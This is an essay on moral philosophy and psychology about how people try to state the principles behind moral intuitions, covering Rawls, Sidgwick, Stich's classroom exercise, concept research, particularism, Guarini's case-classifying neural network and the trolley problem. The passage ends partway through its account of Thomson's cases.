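# Stating the principles behind moral intuitions: case by case, systematically, and with machines

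## Moral intuitions, implicit theories and the attempt to state them

People judge many acts to be right or wrong, often quickly and confidently, and their judgements are fairly consistent. They are much worse at stating the rules they follow. Philosophers have long tried to write these rules down, and psychologists and computer scientists have since joined them.

Bedke's *Moral Intuition* introduces the subject with two medical cases. In the first, a doctor has one dose of a life-saving drug and six patients who will die without it. One patient needs the whole dose, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people think the doctor may treat the five and let the one die. In the second, five patients need transplants, no organs are available, and a patient in for a check-up is a match for all five. Most people think the doctor may not kill that patient for the organs. Someone can be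 sure of both answers and still be unable to state a rule that explains them. "Save the greater number", for example, fits the first answer but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, notes that people who have to give reasons for their moral intuitions are often "dumbfounded".

A *moral intuition* is a moral judgement that seems right to someone who considers a case or a general claim, and that the person has not inferred from other beliefs. McMahan (2013), in *Moral Intuition*, gives a similar definition and adds that an intuition need not be instant, since a complicated case can take as much study as a complicated painting. "Killing a person is generally wrong" is an intuition for someone who finds it compelling in itself, but not for someone who inferred it from a run of examples or from a belief about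 what God prohibits. People can also have an intuition they no longer believe. As Bedke points out, a person who has become convinced that saving the greater number is always permissible may still find that the transplant killing seems wrong. An investigator who asks only "is this permissible?" could therefore record that person's theory instead of their intuition.

A *verdict* is an intuitive judgement about one case, such as "permissible" or "wrong". A *principle* is a general statement of which features of a case make an act right or wrong. An *implicit theory* is whatever organised set of principles or assumptions would account for a person's verdicts, though the person has not stated it.

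The puzzle dates back at least to 1767, when the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson remarked in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that a peasant or a child can reason, judge and speak with a consistency that will "perplex the logician, the moralist, and the grammarian" when they look for the principle behind it. The legal scholar John Mikhail, who modelled his formal theory of moral judgement on linguistics, quotes the passage. Ferguson assumed that the peasant's judgements are consistent. Whether the peasant has a principle in any stronger sense depends on what "having a principle" means.

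### Three senses of "implicit theory"

An implicit theory might be a rule that a person's mind stores and uses, much as a calculator uses a program for long division. It might be a pattern that only describes the person's dispositions, as Kepler's laws describe a planet's path without being stored in the planet. Or it might be the set of principles that the person would accept after reflection, whether or not those principles produced the person's verdicts.

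One example can separate the three. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke describes two cases that go back to the philosopher Peter Singer. In one, you can save a distant child by giving five dollars to charity. In the other, you can save a child drowning in front of you, but cleaning your shoes afterwards will cost five dollars. Suppose someone thinks it is permissible to keep the money but wrong to walk past the pond. The pattern in those verdicts might be that duties to help weaken with distance. The mechanism behind them might be a response to visible distress rather than to distance itself. And the same person might agree, on hearing the claim, that physical distance does not matter morally in itself, and give up the verdict about the charity.

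A claim about a stored rule needs evidence about the mind. Verdicts alone will seldom settle it, because different rules can give the same verdicts on every case in the sample. "Do not kill" and "do not use a person's body as a means" both forbid the transplant killing and permit the division of the drug. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, therefore used data from patients with brain damage and a very large web survey to decide among four models of moral judgement. They concluded that unconscious and inaccessible principles mediate at least some forms of moral judgement. If people cannot access these principles, their own accounts of them are poor evidence for or against a stored rule.

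A claim about a pattern in people's verdicts requires less evidence. The investigator needs verdicts on a wide range of cases, preferably including some he or she had not seen when framing the principles, and brain data are irrelevant. A claim about the principles people accept on reflection requires different evidence. The investigator has to show people the candidate principles, their awkward consequences and their rivals, and find out what they still accept. People's earlier verdicts are only a starting point for this.

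Writers on method often fail to keep these senses apart. McMahan compares the search for moral principles to the discovery of the syntactic structures that govern speech, and then allows that the search may uncover either what we already believe below the level of awareness or truths we were unaware of. Uncovering such beliefs would be a finding in psychology, while uncovering such truths would be a finding in ethics, which no study of people's minds could establish by itself.

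### Rawls's comparison with grammar

The American philosopher John Rawls made the most influential proposal for this kind of work, in two stages twenty years apart. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, began by settling whose judgements to use. A competent judge has ordinary intelligence, knows the relevant facts, reconsiders opinions when new reasons come up, watches for personal prejudice, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were the judge's own. Rawls refused to define competence by the principles a person holds, because he meant to test principles against competent judges' opinions and such a definition would have made the test circular.

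Rawls then took only "considered" judgements from these judges. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, have looked into the facts and feel certain. Other competent judges must generally agree on similar cases, and nobody may have reached the answer by consciously applying an ethical theory. Rawls also required a real conflict of interests, which excluded every hypothetical case, including the transplant case and most of the examples that moral philosophers have argued over since.

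Rawls wanted to use this material to produce an "explication", a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them deliberately to the same cases would reach the same judgements, case by case. He said that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. The same evidence would count for or against it whether the judgements came from emotion or from a perception of moral truth. The 1951 proposal is therefore about patterns in the judgements, not their causes. Rawls wanted few principles, stated in ordinary language, and thought that a separate principle for each case would achieve nothing.

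Rawls then offered seven principles for settling conflicting claims and tried some of them on the Inquisition. One forbids denying a claim for the sake of another unless there is good evidence that satisfying the first would directly and substantially interfere with the second. The inquisitors held that heretics increased the number of the damned. No ordinary inductive evidence supports that belief, so by this principle their proceedings were unjust. That is the right answer, but the case is easy. Rawls chose it because discussion had long since settled the matter, and he gathered no judgements from anyone.

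Rawls (1971) added a comparison with language in *Some Remarks about Moral Theory*, a section of *A Theory of Justice*. Native speakers of English know that "the big red bus" sounds right and "the red big bus" does not, but few can say why. A linguist tries to write down principles that sort sentences as speakers do. Citing the linguist Noam Chomsky, Rawls observed that this work requires theoretical constructions far beyond the rules of grammar that speakers can recite. He expected that describing our sense of justice would likewise take more than familiar maxims, and thought a correct account might eventually need "fairly sophisticated mathematics".

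On this view, being dumbfounded is normal, and failing to state a principle is not evidence of lacking one. The comparison with grammar also supports starting with a very small sample. Because describing one speaker's grammar teaches us a good deal about language in general, Rawls proposed to begin with one educated person's sense of justice, and in the book he counted only the views of the author and the reader. This part of the analogy is weaker, because speakers of one language agree closely about most sentences, and it is far less clear that people agree as closely about justice. Rawls assumed that people's considered views, after reflection, would either roughly coincide or divide along a few traditional lines.

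Rawls also saw that the comparison has limits. Astronomers cannot change the motions of the planets to suit a theory they like better, but a person who sees the principle behind a moral judgement may well decide to change the judgement, and may do so even when the principle fits perfectly. Rawls thought grammatical judgements could also shift a little in this way, though he expected no substantial revision of them.

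### Reflective equilibrium

This possibility of revision led Rawls to the idea of *reflective equilibrium*, the state a person reaches after adjusting verdicts and principles to each other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the search for it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

The procedure starts with a person's verdicts on particular cases. The person sets aside those made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or with something to gain, and looks for principles that imply and explain the rest. Where a principle and a verdict conflict, the person must revise or drop one of them. The person then tests the revised set on further cases and repeats the process.

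McMahan observes that it seems worse to kill a dog than a mouse, apparently because the dog loses more by dying. This suggests the principle that the more the victim loses, the worse the killing. But the principle also implies that killing an elderly person is less wrong than killing someone in the prime of life, which seems false. One could restrict the principle to animals, but would then have to explain why people are different. Or one could keep the principle unrestricted and give up the verdict about the elderly. McMahan advises that when a principle has great explanatory power and no easy repair would reconcile it with our verdicts, it may be worth giving up some of those verdicts to keep it. He does not say how much explanatory power justifies giving up how many verdicts, and for decades hardly anyone tried to. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021)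 found almost no earlier attempts to state the method of reflective equilibrium formally, and offered their own.

The method has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, a person considers only principles that more or less match their existing judgements, and smooths out the irregularities. In the wide form, they consider every set of principles that might plausibly win acceptance, together with the philosophical arguments for each, and may end up with quite different views. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow form to a grammar of a person's moral competence. The comparison is apt, but it reveals a tension in Rawls's position. He held that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide form, yet the more closely a moral theory resembles a grammar, the less of the wide method it has used.

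Rawls admitted that nobody can examine every possible theory, and he considered only a few traditional ones. He left open whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether there is only one, and whether a person's starting point affects where they end up. If it does, two careful people could reach equilibrium with incompatible principles.

McMahan raises a different worry. If mutual fit is all that justifies a belief, then any belief could be given up, however compelling, and enough adjustments could in theory replace every conviction a person began with. He prefers to treat the deeper principles as the foundation and verdicts about cases as evidence of what those principles are. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick trusted intuitions about general principles more than intuitions about cases. McMahan replies that people do not know what they are accepting until they have seen what a principle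 implies in particular cases.

### Describing a morality and justifying it

An account of moral intuitions has *descriptive adequacy* if it accounts for the verdicts people give, and *normative adequacy* if it is right about what people ought to do. It can have one without the other. McMahan notes that the vast majority of white people in the American South before the Civil War thought it obvious that slavery was justified. A set of principles that reproduced their verdicts exactly would be descriptively adequate for that population but normatively inadequate, because it would permit slavery.

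Singer argues from this gap, in a passage that Bedke quotes, that a normative theory does not try to explain our common intuitions at all, and might reject every one of them and still be the best theory available. Bedke answers that Singer has mistaken what the theory explains. Moral theory explains why the transplant killing is wrong, while psychology explains why people have the intuition that it is. Similarly, an astronomer explains a planet's position, not why somebody saw it there. This answer works if the killing is in fact wrong, as it seems to be. Bedke therefore needs the premise that a moral claim's seeming true gives some defeasible justification for believing it. Anyone who uses a description that fits our intuitions to advise people how to act relies on a similar premise.

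In 1951 Rawls had tried to require more of a moral principle than that it fit people's judgements. He held that a justifiable principle should explicate the considered judgements of competent judges, win their free acceptance after open discussion, settle cases that still trouble them (his example was punishment), and lead them to give up some judgements that conflict with it. To illustrate the last test, he noted that people often blame others for traits they could not have avoided, and that many withdraw the blame when someone points out that it conflicts with a rule they accept. These tests are useful, but most of them measure what competent people can be brought to agree on, so a bias shared by all the judges would pass.

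### Piecemeal and systematic methods

Most attempts to state moral principles have used a *piecemeal method*, in which someone proposes a principle for a few cases, tests it on a new case and amends it, with no rule for choosing the cases. After the transplant case, "save the greater number" might become "save the greater number unless that means killing someone", until a critic thinks of a case in which killing one to save five seems permissible. The method is quick and has exposed many bad principles, but it can't show how good the surviving one is. Rawls warned that a counterexample may show only that the theory is wrong somewhere, which we already know, when the important thing is "how often and how far" it is wrong. Measuring how often a principle is wrong requires first specifying which cases to count.

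A *systematic method* is a procedure fixed in advance that covers a defined range of cases or principles and specifies how to compare the candidates. Sidgwick made an early attempt at one in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He went through the duties that common-sense morality recognises, among them benevolence, justice, truthfulness and promise-keeping, and tried to state each one exactly. He then tested whether the results could stand as axioms by asking whether their terms were clear, whether they still seemed self-evident on careful reflection, whether they were consistent with one another, and whether competent people agreed on them.

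Promising is a typical example. Everyone agrees that one should keep a promise, but Sidgwick found that this agreement held only when both sides understood the promise in the same way, no force or fraud was involved, keeping it would not harm the person who received it or burden the giver disproportionately, and circumstances had not materially changed. He concluded that common sense was a useful guide to ordinary life but that its maxims were not axioms. He counted as axioms only a few very abstract principles, such as that the good of one person matters no more than the equal good of another.

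Sidgwick, a single Cambridge philosopher, relied on his own knowledge of common opinion, and a modern reader would want more evidence than that. But he stated the range of his survey and the tests he used, so a critic can check it item by item. He also had both kinds of adequacy in mind. In a sentence that Rawls quotes, he wrote of principles by which common moral thought "may be at once systematized and corrected".

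### Four questions for any attempt

Attempts to state the principles behind moral intuitions differ so much in style that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What data went in? They may be one author's verdicts, a class's answers, survey responses, recorded decisions, or the output of a language model, which is an AI system trained on text that answers questions and reasons in words. The choice settles whose morality the result can describe.
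2. What form did the principles take? A sentence in ordinary English, a set of axioms and a table of numerical weights can all sort cases into right and wrong, but a person can consciously follow only some of them.
3. How did the authors measure fit? The gap between what a model predicts for a case and what people judged, or what a better model predicts, is a *residual*. Small residuals on the cases used to build the model prove little, because of *overfitting*: a model can match the accidents and errors in the judgements at hand, at the price of failing on new cases. A separate principle for every verdict would fit perfectly and predict nothing.
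4. What could show the result to be wrong?

The last is the hardest to answer for any method that allows verdicts to be revised. By Rawls's 1951 standard for explication, principles clearly failed if they contradicted, or did not cover, even one considered judgement. Reflective equilibrium relaxes that condition by letting the theorist reject the judgement instead, and a theorist who may discard any inconvenient verdict can protect any principles from counterexamples. Rawls had seen this danger when he first let principles overrule judgements. He thought it desirable, "although not essential", that anyone who discards a verdict be able to explain it away, for example by a factual mistake or an admitted bias.

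## Why eat pigs and not babies? A classroom search for a hidden rule

The American philosopher Stephen Stich taught a large undergraduate course on contemporary moral issues for many years. One of his favourite exercises was to ask students why they thought it acceptable to eat pigs but not babies. Stich (2012), in *Moral Philosophy and Mental Representation*, describes the exercise and argues that the rule his students were looking for may not exist. White (2013), in *Models of Moral Cognition*, traces the essay to a 1989 talk that Stich published in 1993.

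### The exercise

Stich began by pointing out that if one act is right and another wrong, they must differ in some non-moral respect. Philosophers call this the *supervenience* of the moral on the non-moral. Any two real cases differ in some such respect, so Stich asked the students to name a difference that they seriously accepted as justifying the moral distinction, and that would presumably justify a similar distinction wherever else it turned up.

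Most of the students ate meat. They saw nothing wrong with raising pigs for pork chops, as long as farmers treated the pigs well and killed them painlessly. Stich then described rich gourmets who pay couples to have babies and eat the babies. The students were horrified, and he asked them what the morally relevant difference was between the two cases.

Stich first ruled out intelligence, since an adult pig is more intelligent, more self-conscious and more aware of its surroundings than a human baby. The students usually answered that a baby has the *potential* to become a rational adult. He then changed the case to involve people without that potential. In one version, the gourmets treat the sperm so that the children will have severe intellectual disabilities and never be as rational as a normal pig. In another, they collect extremely senile patients from hospitals, choosing those with no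 close relatives or friends. The students did not want the gourmets to eat these people either.

A student would then say that the difference was species. Another often replied that this was "speciesism" and looked a lot like racism. Stich asked anyone who wasn't persuaded to suppose that people of Icelandic descent turned out to have a different number of chromosomes and could have children only with each other. They would be a separate species, but still good citizens, friends, scientists and poets. The students conceded that eating Icelanders would be wrong, and so that species alone does not determine what we may eat.

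At this point some students began to doubt that it was acceptable to eat pigs. A few came back years later to tell Stich that they had been strict vegetarians since the course.

The students may have given up too early. The table compares their verdicts on killing for food with four rules. Each rule forbids killing a creature for food if it has the feature in the column heading.

| Case | Students' verdict | More intelligent than a pig | Potential to become rational | Human | Belongs to a kind whose normal adults are rational |
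|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | acceptable | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Healthy baby | wrong | fails | fits | fits | fits |
| Infant without potential | wrong | fails | fails | fits | fits |
| Senile patient | wrong | fails | fails | fits | fits |
| Icelander | wrong | fits | fits | fails | fits |

No student in Stich's account proposed the rule in the last column, but it fits every verdict. A critic could attack it with another case, such as a single pig that learns to reason, or ask why the treatment of one creature should depend on what others of its kind can do. The second objection raises a good question about whether the rule is right, but it does not affect how well the rule fits. Stich's exercise refutes three rules, but it does not show that there is no rule to find.

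Saying that babies, unlike pigs, have a right not to be eaten would not have helped the students, since it only restates the verdict. Väyrynen makes the same point about "murder is always wrong" in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*. If "murder" means wrongful killing, everyone can accept the sentence without learning anything from it.

### What the search assumes

Stich compares the exercise with a passage in Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus defines justice as speaking the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates asks whether one should return a friend's weapons if the friend has gone out of his mind. Nobody thinks so, and the definition fails. Plato and the students both tested a general condition against judgments about particular cases and dropped it at the first exception, though Plato wanted to define a concept and the students wanted to find a boundary between creatures.

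Stich noticed that this procedure, oddly, relies on the knowledge it is meant to provide. In another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks for a definition of piety so that he can tell which acts are pious, but he tests each definition against judgements about which acts are pious. People must already be able to make those judgements, and Stich's argument starts from this prior knowledge.

1. Anyone who tests a rule against verdicts assumes that those verdicts draw on something the person already knows.
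2. The search makes most sense if this knowledge consists of *necessary and sufficient conditions*: features that every member of the category has, and that nothing outside the category has in full.
3. Psychological research suggests that such conditions play little or no part when people sort things into everyday categories.
4. If moral categories work in the same way, the conditions that philosophers have been looking for do not exist.

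Stich thought this would explain why the search had gone on for so long with so little success.

### Prototypes and remembered examples

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her associates, who began publishing in the 1970s. When people rate how typical various fruits are, they reliably put apples above lemons, lemons above coconuts and coconuts above olives. They are also quicker to confirm that a typical fruit is a fruit, and they name typical fruits first when asked for examples. If people checked each item against a definition, an olive would pass or fail just as an apple does, and it is not obvious why the olive should take longer.

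A simple calculation predicts these ratings. Experimenters ask people to list the properties of several kinds of bird. The experimenters then weight each property by the number of kinds for which people mention it, and add up the weights for each kind. Suppose there are only three kinds. People say that a canary has feathers, flies, is small and sings, that a vulture has feathers and flies, and that a penguin has feathers. Feathers then get a weight of 3, flying 2, and smallness and singing 1 each, so the canary scores 7, the vulture 5 and the penguin 3. People find birds with high scores typical and classify them quickly.

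Psychologists have two main explanations for such results. On the *prototype* theory, a person stores a summary of the features typical of a category and counts a new item as a member if it is similar enough to the summary. On the *exemplar* theory, the person stores particular examples, such as a spaniel from childhood, and compares new items with those. A student who thinks in exemplars might condemn the baby farm because it resembles murders they have heard of, and accept the pig farm because it resembles other farms. Neither judgement would involve a rule about potential or species. Stich suggested this might also be why moral teachers prefer parables and stories to definitions.

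Stich acknowledged that psychologists had already concluded that neither theory fully explained even the concepts of fruit and bird, and that concepts might work differently in different domains. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had run experiments on moral concepts such as justice or responsibility, or on the category of things it is acceptable to kill for food, so his fourth premise was a guess by analogy.

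### Experiments on moral concepts

Hampton (1981), in *An investigation of the nature of abstract concepts*, had tested eight concepts, including "a crime" and "a just decision". Thirty-two students listed features they thought important for deciding whether something fell under each concept. Others supplied examples, and five judges sorted these into typical members, atypical members, related non-members and unrelated non-members. Hampton kept sixteen examples for each concept. Another group of students rated how far each example had each feature, and he added up the ratings.

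If the prototype theory is right, typical members should score highest and unrelated non-members lowest. The order for "a crime" was nearly perfect and needed only three swaps between neighbours to correct it, while "a just decision" needed seven and "a rule" twenty-one. Hampton also looked for definitions made up of necessary features, and found one only for "a science". The eight examples of just decisions shared only two of the listed features: someone made them, and they were based on moral principles. Even "is fair" did not apply to all eight, which included the death sentence and the declaration of war in 1939.

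These results weakly support Stich's guess. Only four students rated the examples for each concept, and Hampton pooled their answers. If people disagree about whether the death sentence is just, a pooled list will show no common feature even if each person has a clear definition. Some norms also have definitions because people wrote them. Hampton recalls serving on a London jury whose judge listed the propositions jurors had to be sure of before convicting someone of receiving stolen goods.

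Hampton's account of a prototype concept also exposes a gap in Stich's argument. He says that an item falls under such a concept if and only if it has enough of the features on a list, though no single feature is required. That is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, and a philosopher could write it down and test it, even though it isn't the kind Socrates wanted. A rule can also fit people's verdicts without being stored in their minds. So even if Stich is right that people don't carry short definitions of moral concepts in their heads, some principle might still describe their verdicts, and they might accept one on reflection.

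The exemplar theory also faces an objection. In *Autism, Episodic Memory, and Moral Exemplars*, Stout argues that a remembered good deed, such as helping in a soup kitchen last Thanksgiving, can serve as a moral example only if one remembers the people, the setting and the feelings involved. That takes *episodic memory*, the memory for particular events. Bruck and colleagues, whom Stout cites, found that autistic children recalled their own past, and a magic show they had taken part in several days before, in less detail and less accurately than other children. Stout maintains that some people with this difficulty still make sound moral judgements, so such judgements cannot require remembered examples. The argument is suggestive, but a weak memory may still hold enough examples to judge by. Even if some people manage without exemplars, most people may still use them.

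### Rules, theories and beliefs about the world

Stich himself pointed out that moral knowledge might be a system of interacting rules, like the grammar in Rawls's comparison, rather than a set of definitions. Or it might resemble whatever lets a doctor make a diagnosis or a reader follow a story set in a restaurant. In each of these cases, people make subtle and apparently systematic judgements with little access to what produces them. Stich concluded that only research across several disciplines could show which comparison is best.

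Concepts may instead be structured like small theories. In an experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, people heard about an animal that looked and sounded like a horse and wore a saddle, but had the insides of a cow. Older children and adults said it was a cow. They seem to have relied on a belief about what makes something the kind of animal it is, rather than on its resemblance to typical horses.

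Park, in *The Theory-Theory of Moral Concepts*, applies this idea to ethics but acknowledges that no experiment had tested it directly for moral concepts. On Park's view, a person's concept of wrongness may include general principles that explain their more specific rules, as "obey God's commands" might explain "do not steal". It may also include principles about causes. Park cites a study by Paharia and colleagues about a developer who owns toxic land. Some people read that the developer cleaned up 40 per cent of the land and built houses there. Others read that the developer sold it to a lesser-known firm, which built houses without cleaning up any of it. People judged the developer less unethical in the second version, although the land ended up dirtier. Park infers that they were applying a principle that causing harm directly is worse than causing it indirectly. That is plausible, but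 a prototype theorist could say that directness is a heavily weighted feature of typical wrongdoing.

Verdicts may also depend on beliefs that are not moral. In *Folk Theories in the Moral Domain*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo studied *folk theories*, the coherent and fairly abstract sets of beliefs people use to predict and explain the world. Some psychologists had suggested that views on abortion or assisted suicide depend on dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body. Gottlieb and Lombrozo built a questionnaire to measure this and related beliefs, such as belief in a soul and in free will. The scores predicted people's views on abortion, physician-assisted suicide, stem cell research and two kinds of cloning. Those views were linked to whether people thought science could explain the mind and whether they felt such explanations would make life less valuable, rather than to the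 belief that minds are distinct from brains. This held after the researchers controlled for politics, religiosity, sensitivity to disgust and thinking style. It is still a correlation, and they accept that disgust might produce the belief about science instead of the other way round.

They also note that vegetarians credit animals with a wider range of mental states than meat-eaters do. Many vegetarians also find the thought of eating meat disgusting, but those who gave it up for moral reasons do not report being especially prone to disgust, and their disgust at meat grows over the years. So a conviction reached by argument can later become an intuition. If Stich's students accept pig farming partly because they think little goes on in a pig's mind, a search confined to moral principles will miss part of what produces their verdict.

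### Dancy's particularism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Stich and doubts that morality needs principles at all. This view is called *moral particularism*, and its opponents are *generalists*. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, Dancy distinguishes absolute principles, under which every act of some type is wrong, from contributory principles, under which a feature always counts against an act but may be outweighed by other features. Counterexamples like the one about the friend's weapons threaten absolute principles but not contributory ones, because one can say that owing something is always some reason to return it, and that the danger matters more.

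Dancy also attacks contributory principles, with the *holism of reasons*, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. If something looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Wiping a man's brow is considerate, which is normally a reason to do it, but it is no reason if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody.

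A generalist can add exceptions, saying that a promise gives a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy replies that only the promise is the reason, and the absence of force just allows it to count as one. He asks why every reason should need a list of conditions that guarantees it counts. His reply is fair, but someone who wants to predict verdicts needs to know when a promise counts, and could use the list to find out.

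Particularism threatens the assumption in Stich's exercise that if a difference in species justifies treating pigs and babies differently, it must presumably also justify treating Icelanders and other people differently. Dancy rejects inferences of this form. He thinks a student could hold that species matters in one comparison and not in the other. The student would owe some explanation, but not a general principle. Dancy even raises the possibility that it is enough for some relevant difference to exist, even if one has no idea what it is. A student could defend the verdict about pigs this way, but a slave-owner who felt sure that some relevant difference existed and could not name it could defend his own verdict in the same way. So the mere existence of a difference cannot be enough for anyone who wants to correct moral opinion as well as describe it.

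### The argument from patterns

Dancy answers three objections that particularism leaves moral thought irrational, and he thinks the hardest is that it cannot explain how people learn from moral experience. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) press a version of this objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They observe that moral judgement responds to descriptive information. When we hear that someone broke a promise, we think the act was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also cost many more lives. People acquire this ability from a limited number of examples, then apply words like "right" to new cases. If right acts had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, the old examples would not help people judge the new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern,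 whether or not anyone can state it.

The argument is strong, but it does not refute the holism of reasons. A category could contain everything that is either red or square but not both. Redness would then count in favour of membership when the object is not square and against it when the object is square, but the pattern would still be definite. Hampton describes experiments by Shepard and colleagues in which people learned by trial and error to sort eight items that varied in three features. Some of the sorting rules had this either-but-not-both form.

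Dancy suggested that *artificial neural networks* might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. These are computer programs that adjust numerical connections between simple units until their outputs match a set of examples. The Canadian philosopher Marcello Guarini built one to test this. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a network that takes in a case one phrase at a time, such as "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", and outputs 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases, giving it a verdict for each but no moral rule, and tested it on another 267.

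Guarini used the network to study an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In her thought experiment, you wake up to find that strangers have connected your kidneys to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may walk away, and Thomson argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini trained the network on the verdicts of someone who disagrees with her, and who thinks it is permissible to let a person die to escape an imposed burden but not to kill for the same purpose. Each type of case appeared four times in training and 33 times in the test, and the network gave the expected answer every time.

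Guarini then examined the 24 internal units that the network uses to represent each case. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end of the main dimension, while self-defence and escape from an imposed burden moved it towards the permissible end. The network classified one case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though it was closer to the permissible cases by a statistical measure of distance. Guarini suggests that something similar might happen in a person who condemns abortion after rape, then comes across Thomson's example and is surprised by its force.

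Guarini concludes that contributory principles describe the network better than a strong form of holism does, because killing and escape from a burden each shift its verdicts in a consistent direction. Dancy was right that a system can learn to sort cases without being told a rule, but what the network learned looked more regular than he might have hoped. The experiment is small, and Guarini left the network less to learn by choosing the verdicts and describing every case in terms of motives and consequences that people already regard as relevant. He also trained it to give running verdicts as each phrase came in, which may have taught it to treat the phrases separately. Later projects have used much larger networks and real people's judgements.

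### Why a learnable pattern may have no short statement

Suppose that ten features count in favour of an act and that people call it permissible when at least six are present. A learner could pick up this rule from examples. But stating it in the traditional way, as a list of sufficient combinations, would take 210 combinations, and no single feature would be necessary. "At least six of the ten" is much shorter, but it works only because every feature counts equally. If the weights differ, the statement has to include them, and if the weight of one feature depends on which others are present, it has to include that too. Guarini's small network stores what it has learned in hundreds of numbers.

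Supervenience guarantees that a complete statement exists, since one could in principle list every possible situation with its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that particularists and generalists generally agree that such a list is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. The learner cannot have memorised it either. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of case and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways of sorting them. Any given new case is permissible in exactly half of the sortings that agree with the examples seen so far, so a learner who took every sorting equally seriously would learn nothing about new cases. Learners have to favour some patterns over others, which is what Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument requires. But the patterns that a brain or a network favours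 may not be short when stated in English.

Guarini calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short enough for a person to use as a premise in reasoning. He thinks the direction in which a feature counts may be surveyable even where its weight is not. Stich's students might have said, for example, that being human, being rational and having the potential to become rational each count heavily against killing a creature for food. This is easy to state and fits all five cases in the exercise. But to decide whether one may eat a chimpanzee, which is not human but can reason a little, one would also need to know how much a little reasoning counts.

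## The trolley problem: fifty years of proposing and amending principles

Since 1967 philosophers have applied the piecemeal method to one small family of cases more persistently than to any other. A runaway tram, or trolley, is heading for five people, and someone can save them only by an act that kills one other person. The act seems permissible in some versions and wrong in others. The *trolley problem* is to explain the difference. A Harvard course handout, *Case Study 2* (2007), gives two reasons to care about the answer, besides the puzzle's own interest. First, a principle that explained the clear cases could settle similar ones in which our intuitions are less clear. Second, the transplant case, a standard counterexample to utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best results), is more convincing if a defensible principle supports it.

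### Foot's tram

The trolley problem comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined a tram driver who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first track and one on the second. She compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

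Catholic moralists already had a principle that separates these cases. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. The driver does not need the man on the track to die, and would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar" if the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall. If the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to kill him some other way, because his plan requires a death.

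Foot had once found this convincing. One difficulty is deciding what counts as part of the aim. Suppose a fat man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers as the water rises. If they freed themselves with a stick of dynamite, they could claim that they only meant to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes it.

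Foot's main objection was a case in which five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they cannot move. His death would be a side effect, since it is of no use to anyone, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot therefore proposed instead that our *negative duties* not to injure people are generally stricter than our *positive duties* to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital staff would be injuring one person to help others. A doctor who divides a scarce drug among five patients instead of giving it all to one is only choosing whom to help.

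This covers all her main cases, but one variation needed some adjustment. If doctors deliberately let a beggar starve because they want his body for research, they withhold help and inflict no injury. Foot suggested that people presumably see this as a violation of a negative duty anyway. That saves the principle, but it uses the verdict to classify the act. In a reply that the journal printed directly after the essay, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe challenged one of Foot's verdicts. She saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to one patient and letting five die, and argued that none of the five could complain that the doctor owed the drug to him.

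### The bystander, the footbridge and the loop

Thomson (1985) challenged Foot's principle in *The Trolley Problem* with a case in which the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Under Foot's principle, he therefore may not kill one person to save the five, but Thomson thought that he may.

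Thomson tested whether Foot's account could be rescued by saying only that killing five is worse than killing one. In her example, a surgeon has poisoned five patients to inherit their money and now repents. If he does not take organs from a healthy visitor, he will have killed five people instead of one, but he still may not operate. A narrower rule, about a choice between killing five and killing one here and now, gives the right answer for the surgeon and the driver but doesn't explain the bystander's case.

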